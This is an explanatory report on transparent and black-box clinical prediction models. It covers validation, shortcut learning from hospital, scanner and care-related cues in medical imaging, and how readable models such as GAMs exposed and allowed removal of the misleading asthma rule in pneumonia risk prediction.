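# Transparent and Black-Box Models in Clinical Care: Unreliable Signals, Amplified Bias and Medical Knowledge

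## What makes a clinical model transparent or a black box?

A clinical prediction model is a formula that takes facts about a patient and returns an estimate of risk. The estimate may concern the present (whether a patient has pneumonia) or the future (whether she will die within 30 days), and doctors use it to decide whom to test, treat, watch or send home. Researchers publish many such models. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 400 for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and add that very few models of any kind reach routine practice.

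Some clinical models are short enough to write on an index card. Others consist of millions of numbers, or belong to a company that keeps the formula secret, so the doctor who sees the score can't tell how the model produced it. Clinicians, statisticians and computer scientists disagree about whether medicine should accept such models.

### Training and testing a model

A model is a formula built from the records of past patients. Each record contains features, which are facts that would be available at the time of prediction, such as age, blood pressure, a symptom or the brightness of each point in an X-ray. It also contains a label, the recorded answer that the model should predict, such as "died" or "pneumonia". In training, a computer adjusts the numbers in the formula until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The formula then predicts the labels of new patients, which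 nobody knows yet.

Somebody has to decide what counts as the right label. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has no single decisive test, so Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, labeled cases as sepsis when hospital records showed worsening organ function, plus a culture of body fluid and a course of antibiotics close together in time. This label depends partly on what doctors suspected and ordered.

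The usual measure of a clinical model's success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. No fixed value counts as good enough, since 0.8 may count as high where strong predictors exist and 0.6 may count as high where they do not.

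The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, not how accurate the estimated risks are. Halving every patient's estimated risk would leave the AUC unchanged. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found an AUC of 0.81, but among patients with an estimated risk above 30%, the observed risk was about 5 to 30 percentage points lower than estimated. The choice of test patients can also inflate the AUC, since a sample full of obvious cases is easy to rank.

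A model tends to do best on the patients it was trained on, because it also fits chance patterns in their data. This is called overfitting. Collins and colleagues showed this using the records of 20,207 injured patients. They predicted death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten variables of random noise, and repeated this on hundreds of random samples. A model built on all the data had an AUC of 0.815. In small samples, the AUC measured on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average much too high.

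Developers therefore often hold back some patients at random and test the model on them. This can expose overfitting, but the held-out patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, with the same machines, laboratory ranges and coding habits, and Collins and colleagues consider it a misnomer to call the two groups independent. If a quirk of the hospital's data lets the model predict the outcome in the training patients, it will do the same in the held-out patients. External validation means testing the model on patients from places or times that supplied none of its training data. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, connect it with whether a model can be used in a new setting, which a test within the original population cannot establish. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review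 of models for intensive care, only a third of the studies included external validation. Where internal and external results could be compared, the AUC was often lower in external validation, by nearly 0.05 to 0.1.

The AUC can fall further, as it did for the first version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled outside tests on more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, with results from 0.54 to 0.72 at different sites. The second version did better when Wong and colleagues tested it in four health systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. However, each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so the test used later patients from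 the same system. At the system with the AUC of 0.92, where sepsis was rare, four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis when the alarm was set to catch 60% of cases.

### What counts as a black box

A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives two possible reasons: the formula is too complicated for any human to understand, or it is proprietary and outsiders cannot see it. Epic's sepsis models illustrate the difference. Version 1 was a form of logistic regression, a simple type of model that can be written out as a list of weights, but hospitals could not read it because it was Epic's property. Version 2 adds together many decision trees, so publishing it would not be enough to make it readable. The same is true of language models. Anyone can download all the numbers that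 make up some of them, but nobody can trace a diagnosis by reading those numbers.

A transparent model is one whose complete working a person can read and check. Many authors write "interpretable", "intelligible" or "glass-box" instead. Developers get such a model by restricting in advance what training may produce. In a simple case of the scheme that Rudin and colleagues set out, the computer looks for the formula that minimises

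average error on the training patients + C × number of terms in the formula,

where the developer chooses C. With C at zero only the error counts. As C rises, the computer keeps a term only if it reduces the error enough to pay for itself, and the formula gets shorter. A developer can impose other restrictions as well, for instance that risk must never fall as age rises, or that all weights must be small whole numbers.

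Transparency comes in degrees. Rudin and colleagues distinguish models whose full calculation a person can understand from models that allow only a partial view. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once, so a list of 130 weights is much less transparent than a list of five, even though both can be inspected. A readable model is not necessarily a good one, but reading it helps a doctor decide whether to trust it.

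An after-the-fact explanation uses a second method to explain a black box's output without changing the model itself. Two widely used programs, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature contributed to one patient's prediction. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result. Rudin and colleagues compare a saliency map to an estate agent who attributes the price of a house to the roof and the backyard without saying how either affected the price. The explanation may also fail to match what the model did, because a separate method produced it.

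### A risk score by hand

Many risk models calculate in log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If 10% of a group of patients die, the odds of death are 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11, and the log odds are -2.2. If the model adds 1.0 to the log odds for a particular finding, such as a low oxygen reading, a patient with that finding has log odds of -2.2 + 1.0 = -1.2. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of -1.2 converts this to odds of 0.30, and dividing 0.30 by 1.30 gives the patient's risk of death, 23%.

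A second finding worth +1.0 would bring the log odds to -0.2 and the risk to 45%, an increase of 22 percentage points, compared with 13 for the first. Each +1.0 multiplies the odds by the same factor, 2.7. Statisticians accept the uneven effect on risk because the probability stays between 0 and 1, however high or low the sum goes. Features measured on a scale work the same way. In an example from the tutorial *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, each year of age adds 0.05 to the log odds of death, so twenty years add 1.0.

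This calculation needs no second method to explain it. A doctor can see that the oxygen reading raised the estimated risk from 10% to 23%, and if someone entered the reading incorrectly, she can subtract the 1.0 it added.

### From points scores to language models

Points scores are the most readable models in use, since a doctor can add them up without a computer. Rudin and colleagues reprint one for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 if it reaches 40, and loses 6 for being female. Anyone with more than 1 point screens positive. A man therefore screens positive on any one of these items, while a woman needs at least 8 points before the deduction, for example by being 60 or older and having high blood pressure. An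 AUC would not reveal this difference, but a sleep specialist can see it in the list and judge whether it is reasonable.

Logistic regression extends the worked example to more features, each with its own weight in log odds. The weights are decimals that few people could memorise, but readers can inspect them. Rounding them to whole-number points can lose information. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with two large weights, 5.3 and 6.1, and many weights of around 0.3 or less. Rounding leaves 5, 6 and a row of zeros, although the small weights together may have carried a good deal of information. Generalized additive models (GAMs) replace the single weight for each feature with a curve, so that risk can climb steeply between the ages of 70 and 80 and hardly at all between 30 and 40. Readers can inspect these curves in one plot per feature.

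Boosted trees are harder to read than a single decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and a short one looks much like a triage protocol. Boosting trains small trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results, often from hundreds of trees. Each tree is easy to follow, but the same feature may appear in dozens of them, combined with different features each time, and no reader can keep track of its total effect. Boosting can still produce a transparent model if each tree uses only one feature, because all the trees for that feature then add up to a single curve. The result is a generalized additive model (GAM).

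Image networks and language models are the most opaque. A single pixel or word fragment means little by itself, and the calculation uses millions of numbers, or billions in the larger language models. Some image networks are partly readable because they compare parts of a new picture with stored examples and display the comparison. A language model can produce fluent reasons for its answer, but those reasons are also generated text and do not necessarily describe the calculation behind the answer. Researchers disagree about whether the more opaque types are accurate enough to justify being harder to read, and Rudin and colleagues deny that there is any general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

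### Three worries about black boxes

In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, a position paper that reports no new trial, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) argue that medical models must be designed to be readable from the start. They write that a black box may owe its high accuracy to spurious correlations, which do not reflect the medical relation of interest and may not hold in other settings, and that nobody notices until errors appear in practice. The survey by Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, lists documented cases, including a hip fracture system that relied mainly on patient traits and hospital routine and made little use of the X-ray. Transparent models can also pick up misleading signals, but a reader can find them in the model, as with one that treated asthma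 as protective in patients with pneumonia.

Bektaş and Gönen also worry about hidden bias: a model may treat groups of patients unequally through features that stand in for race or another protected trait. Many doctors share this concern. Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, surveyed 941 physicians at American teaching institutions, and 583 of them (62%) feared that AI would replicate and perpetuate human biases. Only clinical errors by AI worried more of them (742, or 79%). Even so, of the 795 who could not use AI at work or did not know whether they were allowed to, 651 said they would use it if they could. The answers date from 2023, and the questionnaire did not define AI or ask about black boxes in particular. Residency coordinators sent out the invitations, so the response rate is unknown. The survey is good evidence that the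 fear is common among academic doctors, but 62% is a poor estimate of its prevalence in the whole profession.

The remaining worry is that a black box predicts without adding to medical knowledge. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in dementia care. A logistic regression shows how strongly a biomarker is associated with an outcome, and with what uncertainty, so a clinician can learn something about the disease from the model itself. A black box gives her a prediction without improving her understanding of the disease. Kang and colleagues call this a missed opportunity in a field where researchers are still working out the mechanisms of disease. Bektaş and Gönen similarly hope that a readable model in cancer research might point to a gene pathway associated with poor survival.

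## How does a model come to rely on an unreliable signal?

A model trained to detect pneumonia learns only from X-rays and their labels, so it learns to use whatever features of the X-rays help it predict the labels. One such feature may be a cloudy patch in the lung, but others may be the make of the scanner or a metal marker in the corner of the X-ray. The scanner and the marker are only spuriously correlated with the disease, and computer scientists call such a cue a shortcut if the model uses it to make predictions.

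### Why training rewards any cue that predicts the label

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected chest X-rays from American hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. The label "pneumonia" was on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Suppose a developer pools these X-rays and trains a network on them. The computer predicts the labels for a batch of X-rays, measures the error, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each number in the network would reduce it. It then adjusts all the numbers accordingly and repeats the process thousands of times, without ever checking why a change reduced the error.

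Suppose that every film from Mount Sinai has a recognisable marker in the corner. The odds of pneumonia are 0.342 / 0.658 = 0.52 with the marker and 0.012 / 0.988 = 0.012 without it, which gives log odds of -0.65 and -4.41. A model given only the marker would minimise its error by adding about 3.8 to the log odds for every film that has one, which multiplies the odds by about 43. A low oxygen reading that adds 1.0 to the log odds multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

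The weight of 3.8 is correct for these two hospitals, because a film with the marker is much more likely to carry the label. It is wrong at a hospital that uses the same marker but has little pneumonia. A logistic regression with a column for the hospital would learn the same weight, but a reader could see it in the list of weights.

Shortcuts are also often easier to pick up than disease, because a marker looks much the same on every film while pneumonia varies. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained a network to judge from one slice of a brain scan whether a person was under 51 or over 57. They chose the training scans so that 90% of each age group came from one sex and from one of two large population studies, one German and one British. The network got the age group right on 96.3% of new scans with the same imbalance, but on only 70.2% of scans where age had no link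 with sex or study. When they reversed the link, accuracy fell to 27.2%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

A developer who had held back some of the original scans at random would have seen only the 96.3%. A random split preserves the link between cue and label in the test set, so a model that uses the shortcut scores well there too. Adding more test patients from the same source would only make the estimate of 96.3% more precise. Held-out patients from that source can expose overfitting but not the shortcut, because the shortcut is a real pattern in the source's data.

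### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues tested whether this happens with ordinary hospital data that nobody had arranged. They used 158,323 chest X-rays, with 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana, where 1.0% of X-rays showed pneumonia. They trained one model on NIH X-rays, another on Mount Sinai's and a third on both, then tested all three on patients whose X-rays had not been used in training.

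The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana. The networks trained on a single hospital also did worse at the other hospital. The NIH network's AUC fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. Neither single-hospital network did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, too few to detect a modest drop.

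The network scored 0.931 on the mixed test films, but on the same films it scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. It did better on the mixture because there it helps to know which hospital a film comes from.

We can work out how much knowing the hospital helps from the full counts. Mount Sinai had 14,515 films with pneumonia and 27,881 without, and NIH had 1,353 with and 110,767 without. A model could ignore the picture and rank every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film. Its AUC would be the share of random pairs, each with one film with pneumonia and one without, that it ranked correctly, counting a tie as half a correct ranking.

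- Of the films with pneumonia, 14,515 / 15,868 = 91.5% come from Mount Sinai.
- Of the films without pneumonia, 110,767 / 138,648 = 79.9% come from NIH.
- The ranking is right when the film with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH: 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731.
- Both films come from the same hospital, and so tie, with probability 0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.252.
- The AUC is 0.731 + 0.252 / 2 = 0.857.

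Zech and colleagues did this on their test films and got 0.861. This ranking ignores the lungs, yet it scores higher than either single-hospital network does on films from its own hospital. About 73% of all pairs consist of a pneumonia film from Mount Sinai and a clear film from NIH. Given the weaker results within each hospital, the jointly trained network could reach 0.931 only by ranking nearly all of those pairs correctly.

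A model can learn to recognize the hospital from the film alone. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital instead of the disease, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films, over 99.9% in both cases. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

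To show that the difference in prevalence caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set had half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new films from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
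| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal rates, the hospital gave no information about the label, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more unequal the rates, the higher its internal score, whichever hospital had more cases. The Indiana scores suggest the opposite trend, but their margins of error are wide (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set and 0.552 to 0.730 for the most unequal one with cases at Mount Sinai). The experiment is therefore strong evidence that unequal prevalence inflates the internal score and weaker evidence that it makes a network worse elsewhere. In the natural data, the jointly trained network had a higher AUC in Indiana than either single-hospital network. The risk there was that a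 doctor in Indiana would see its internal AUC of 0.931 and expect the same performance.

Part of the gap in prevalence may have come from labeling rather than disease. Most Mount Sinai films came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, but the software that labeled them also counted a film as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A network could predict the labels better by recognising Mount Sinai films simply because of how the software had labeled them.

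A model trained and used at a single hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable films was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the emergency films were stored with black and white inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by eye.

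### Scanners, rulers and traces of care

A more extreme case arose during the covid-19 pandemic, when many groups reported near-perfect detection of covid-19 from chest X-rays, often with covid films from one place and comparison films from another. In several of these studies, the comparison patients were children aged one to five, while the covid patients were on average over 40, so a network could separate the groups by the size of the rib cage. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, tried to remove such cues by using frontal films close to their raw form and cropping each one to the lungs to cut away dates, letters and arrows.

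Ben Ahmed and colleagues then trained a network on covid films from Hannover and films of other pneumonias from NIH. The AUC was 1.00 on held-out films from the same two sources, but 0.38, worse than chance, on films from sources the network had never seen. Presumably the cues that appeared with covid in the training films appeared with other pneumonias in the new ones. They regard the perfect score as a warning, since lung findings alone probably cannot separate covid from other pneumonias without error.

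Next they took both groups of films from the same regional health system in Valencia, where one team had prepared them in the same way. The AUC was 0.96 on films from the same sources and 0.63 on films from new ones. Matching the sources helped, but most of the apparent skill still did not carry over to the new films. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also studied covid-19 detectors in 2021, and the title of their paper states that such systems select "shortcuts over signal".

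Dermatologists' photographs of moles sometimes contain artefacts, such as a ruler or ink from a surgical pen. Doctors are more likely to measure or mark a mole that worries them, so the presence of a ruler or ink partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) cites several earlier studies in which networks used rulers as a cue for melanoma.

In all these cases, testing the model on films from another hospital can reveal the shortcut. Signs of medical care are harder to catch, because they accompany the disease nearly everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many of the NIH films labeled "collapsed lung" show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a network may detect the easily visible tube rather than the collapse, which can be subtle. Such a network could pass external validation, since other hospitals use chest tubes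 too. In an emergency department, it might then miss patients whose collapsed lung has not yet been treated, who need it most. Portable scanners are a similar cue for pneumonia, because hospitals use them for patients too ill to move.

Health records without images also contain traces of care. A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried, so the hour of the order may predict a bad outcome whatever the result shows. The label can contain traces of care too. The sepsis label that Wong and colleagues used depended in part on what doctors had ordered, so a model that could see those orders would to some extent be predicting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The model that treated asthma as protective in pneumonia had also learned an effect of care. To expose a trace of care, a tester has to use only the information available when the prediction is needed,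 such as films taken before anyone inserted a tube.

### Encoded or used

The network that identified the hospital in 99.9% of films was built for that purpose. Its success proves that X-rays contain a signature of the hospital, but not that a pneumonia network uses it. The evidence that a pneumonia network does so comes from the experiment on prevalence.

Researchers say that a model encodes a cue if they can recover the cue from the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. To test this, they run images through the unchanged model and train a small second model to predict the cue from those numbers. A model uses a cue if its answer changes when the cue changes and the disease stays the same. Researchers can test this directly by adding the cue to an image or removing it and comparing the two predictions. If they can't edit the cue, as with the hospital an image came from, they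 can test the model on patients in whom the usual link between cue and disease is absent or reversed.

Müller and Berens (2026) found in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* that the two tests can disagree. One of their tasks was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. They added an artificial filter to some of the training scans, so that in 95% of scans the filter was present if the eye had drusen and absent if it was healthy. They then compared ordinary training with several methods meant to prevent shortcuts.

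After ordinary training, the filter could be read from the model's internal numbers with 84% accuracy, and the AUC for drusen was 0.74 on scans where the link between filter and drusen was reversed. One alternative method raised that AUC to 0.93, even though the filter could be read with 96% accuracy. The second model therefore depended less on the filter despite encoding it more clearly. The result for ordinary training varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.15), but a similar pattern appeared in a task with handwritten digits.

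*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) describes earlier work in which clinical models often encoded a patient's age or sex but did not always make unfair predictions as a result. A successful probe is therefore a reason to run the second test before claiming bias, but it cannot replace that test.

### Foundation models in pathology

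Pathology is a good field for testing whether larger and more varied training data removes the signature of any single hospital, because several groups have trained foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) on huge collections of tissue images. Laboratories cut and stain tissue differently and use different scanners, and these differences leave marks on every image.

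*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten pathology foundation models. A second model could predict the medical centre from their internal numbers more accurately than it could predict the type of tissue or cancer. Biological features outweighed centre-specific features in only one of the ten, and only slightly. The study also found evidence that classifiers built on these models relied on the centre-specific features. It traced their mistakes in naming the cancer to images of other cancers from the same centre.

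*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) turned the approach into a public benchmark called PathoROB. The benchmark covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). A model scores high on its robustness index if images with similar internal numbers share a tissue or cancer type, and low if they merely come from the same centre.

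The scores of 20 foundation models ran from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), but Health Capital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that the centre could still be identified for most image patches in all 20. Kömen and colleagues also tried to repair the models after training by evening out the stain colours and adjusting the models' internal numbers to remove differences between centres. Even together, these steps did not eliminate the drop in performance from one centre to another.

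Further training comes closer to making models robust to stain and scanner bias. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the robustness index rose for every fine-tuned model, by 0.048 to 0.366, and that scores tended to converge at around 0.9. The models' ability to group tissue of the same class changed little by comparison. But the index measures what a model encodes, so a high score does not show how a diagnostic tool built on the model will behave at a new hospital.

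### Looking for shortcuts before training

A developer can also examine the data before training a model. Pavlak and colleagues propose two measurements for anything recorded about the images, such as the scanner, the clinic or the presence of a ruler.

The first, which they call utility, is how much knowing the cue would reveal about the label. They measure it as mutual information,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

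where Y is the label, A is the cue and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the pneumonia films from Mount Sinai and NIH, the uncertainty about the label is 0.48 bits for someone who knows nothing about a film and 0.32 bits on average for someone who knows the hospital. The difference, 0.16 bits, means that the hospital alone removes about a third of the uncertainty. A cue unrelated to the label would remove none.

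The other measurement is detectability, or whether a network can find the cue in the image. Pavlak and colleagues measure how much a network's prediction reveals about the cue among images with the same label. Looking only at how well the network predicts the cue across all images can mislead, as they showed with an invented artefact. They left the images untouched and assigned "present" more often to malignant moles. A network still predicted the artefact well above chance, because it could recognise malignancy and guess from there. Their measure correctly showed that the artefact was undetectable.

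Pavlak and colleagues tested the method with real artefacts of known strength, in 36 combinations. It flagged 32. The four it missed all involved compression so light that it had almost no effect on the diagnostic models. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones did more damage when the link with malignancy was reversed. They then applied the method to HAM10000, a widely used public collection of 10,015 skin images from two sites. The greatest concern was an image's source, followed by skin tone, rulers and ink markings. They believed nobody had reported the source as a possible shortcut before.

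A developer can use an audit like this to decide which cues to investigate, but it cannot show that a given model uses a cue. It also covers only cues that someone thought to record, so it would have missed the inverted films at Mount Sinai until someone noticed them.

### Training a model to ignore the cue

Once a developer knows the cue, the simplest remedy is to rebalance the training data. If most films with fluid around the lungs come from men, the computer can draw the films of affected women and unaffected men more often, until sex no longer predicts the label. The alternative is to change what training minimises. Müller and Berens compared several methods, most of which divide the model's internal numbers into two parts, one for the disease and one for the cue, and minimise

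average error on both tasks + λ × statistical dependence between the two parts.

The developer chooses λ, which sets how strongly training penalises information about the cue in the part of the model that predicts the disease. When λ is zero, the parts may share any information. Another method, adversarial training, adds a second model trained to predict the cue and adjusts the first model until the second can no longer do so.

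In a test on chest X-rays, sex matched the label for fluid in 95% of training films. After ordinary training, the AUC was 0.79 on the standard test set and 0.46 on films where the link was reversed. Rebalancing raised these figures to 0.88 and 0.84. The best methods that separate the two parts reached 0.88 and 0.85, no real improvement on rebalancing. Adversarial training reached only 0.64 on the reversed films, and two of the separation methods, used without rebalancing, did little better than ordinary training. On the eye scans, combining rebalancing with separation did help. The AUC on reversed scans was 0.98, against 0.90 for rebalancing alone, although the result for rebalancing alone varied widely between runs.

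Fay and colleagues also found little difference between the two approaches. When sex and age were both shortcuts in chest X-rays, their separation method classified 70.4% of reversed cases correctly, compared with 70.3% for rebalancing and 42.6% for ordinary training. They favor separation partly because rebalancing enlarges the training set, which grew by 224% in the brain scan experiment.

These gains are large, but the experiments tested the remedies under easy conditions. The researchers introduced the link themselves, made it very strong and gave every method the correct value of the cue for each image. With the handwritten digits, Müller and Berens saw no substantial benefit until the link was stronger than 85%. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that someone must name the shortcuts in advance for their method to work, so a hospital couldn't use it to correct for an emergency scanner that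 inverts the picture unless it knew about the inversion.

Testing on patients from elsewhere remains the main safeguard against unknown shortcuts, but developers often skip it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in only 173 (24.5%). Models that answer written questions about an image should also be tested on the same questions with the image removed, which requires no new patients. If the score hardly falls, the wording of the questions was enough to suggest the answers, and the original score is not evidence that the model can read a scan.

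## How does a transparent model let people find and remove a bad signal?

Testing a model at other hospitals can fail to expose a signal that comes from medical care, such as a chest tube. It might also miss the best-known misleading signal in clinical prediction, a history of asthma in patients with pneumonia, which researchers found by reading a model.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s study in which researchers from several institutions compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. About one in ten patients died. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for these lower-risk patients, safer than a hospital stay. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, though on another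 they led by only about 0.02.

A less accurate method in the same comparison produced a list of if-then rules, one of which lowered the estimated risk of any patient with a history of asthma. Doctors do not believe that asthma protects people from pneumonia, but the records did show fewer deaths among asthmatic patients. Caruana and colleagues attributed this to hospitals usually sending these patients straight to intensive care. The researchers planned a clinical trial in which a model would help decide whom to admit. A model with the asthma rule would have advised sending asthmatic patients home without the care that had reduced their deaths.

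The researchers assumed that the neural network, trained on the same records, had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients or without the asthma column, but they withheld it because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then treat pregnancy as protective. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

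Nobody showed that the network had learned the asthma pattern, so this is an inference. The explanation that treatment produced the pattern is also an inference. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, says only that researchers suspect it. Asthma has also been associated with lower mortality in other illnesses. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, 27 of 125 patients with stable asthma died within 28 days (21.6%), compared with 801 of 2,327 patients without asthma (34.4%). All of these patients were in intensive care, so admission alone cannot explain the gap. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* pooled studies of covid-19 patients in Spain and found 22% lower odds of death among those with asthma.

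The right repair depends on why asthmatic patients have a lower risk. Their risk may be lower at home too if the medicines they already take protect them, but not if the protection comes from prompt hospital care.

### Curves that add up

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets with a more flexible transparent model. The data cover 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and 46 features. A generalized additive model (GAM) for these patients has the form

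log odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆).

Here b is a baseline, x₁ is the patient's value for the first feature, such as her age, and f₁ is a curve that gives the amount to add or subtract at that age. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

In a GAM, the contribution of one feature never depends on another. In the pneumonia data it sometimes should: among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, while among the others risk rose with age. A GA2M therefore adds terms for pairs of features:

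log odds of death = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A reader can inspect each pair term as a grid, with one feature along each side and colours showing the amount added. The 46 features form 1,035 possible pairs. The pneumonia model kept ten of these alongside the 46 single-feature terms, for 56 terms in all.

The computer fits the curves by boosting, with one feature per tree. A tree for age might only split the patients at 67 and add a slightly different amount on each side, and many such trees give a curve with many steps. The computer cycles through all the features repeatedly until predictions for held-back patients stop improving. As Caruana (2017) describes in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, the computer then freezes the single-feature curves, searches for pairs of features that account for the remaining errors, and fits a grid for the most important pairs.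 For the pneumonia model, it repeated the whole procedure on 100 random resamples of the patients. The spread between the 100 versions gives each curve its error bars, which are wide where there are few patients.

Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024), in *DNAMite*, a paper on a related type of model, point out that adding 1 to one curve everywhere and subtracting 1 from another leaves every prediction unchanged. The height of a curve would mean nothing if it could shift in this way, so the computer subtracts each curve's average over the training patients from that curve and adds it to b. After this step, called centring, a value above zero means that the feature raises a patient's risk compared with the average.

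Centring also lets people remove a term without changing the average log odds. Suppose that one patient in ten has asthma and that the asthma term is -0.5 for these patients. For the term to average zero, it must be about +0.06 for the other nine. Deleting it raises the asthmatic patient's log odds by 0.5 and lowers each of the others' by about 0.06. The average probability can still change slightly, because equal changes in log odds do not always produce equal changes in probability.

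### Deleting the asthma term

The GA2M also learned the asthma pattern, and its plot shows a drop in risk for patients with asthma. For example, a woman with asthma might have log odds of -1.5 from everything else in the model, which is a predicted risk of 18%. An asthma term of -0.5 would lower her log odds to -2.0, or a risk of 12%. A hospital that admits patients above 15% would then send her home. If a doctor set the asthma term to zero, her predicted risk would return to 18% and the hospital would admit her.

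The doctor can also work out who else the edit affects. It changes the decision for asthmatic patients whose risk the original model put between about 10% and 15% and, because of centring, for a few patients without asthma who were just above the cutoff. The other curves stay the same. Retraining a neural network without the asthma column could change all its numbers, so the doctor couldn't be sure that the rest of the model still worked as before.

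Caruana and colleagues then found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the estimated risk, patterns that the researchers of the 1990s had missed. They suspect that early and aggressive care explains these patterns too, and would delete or redraw both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

Other curves showed how the hospitals had kept their records. Most patients had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, because staff entered 0 when they had not measured it or when they assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a 0, and none had a recorded value between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered the true rate of 80 for a healthy patient, the model's prediction would rely on a range with no data.

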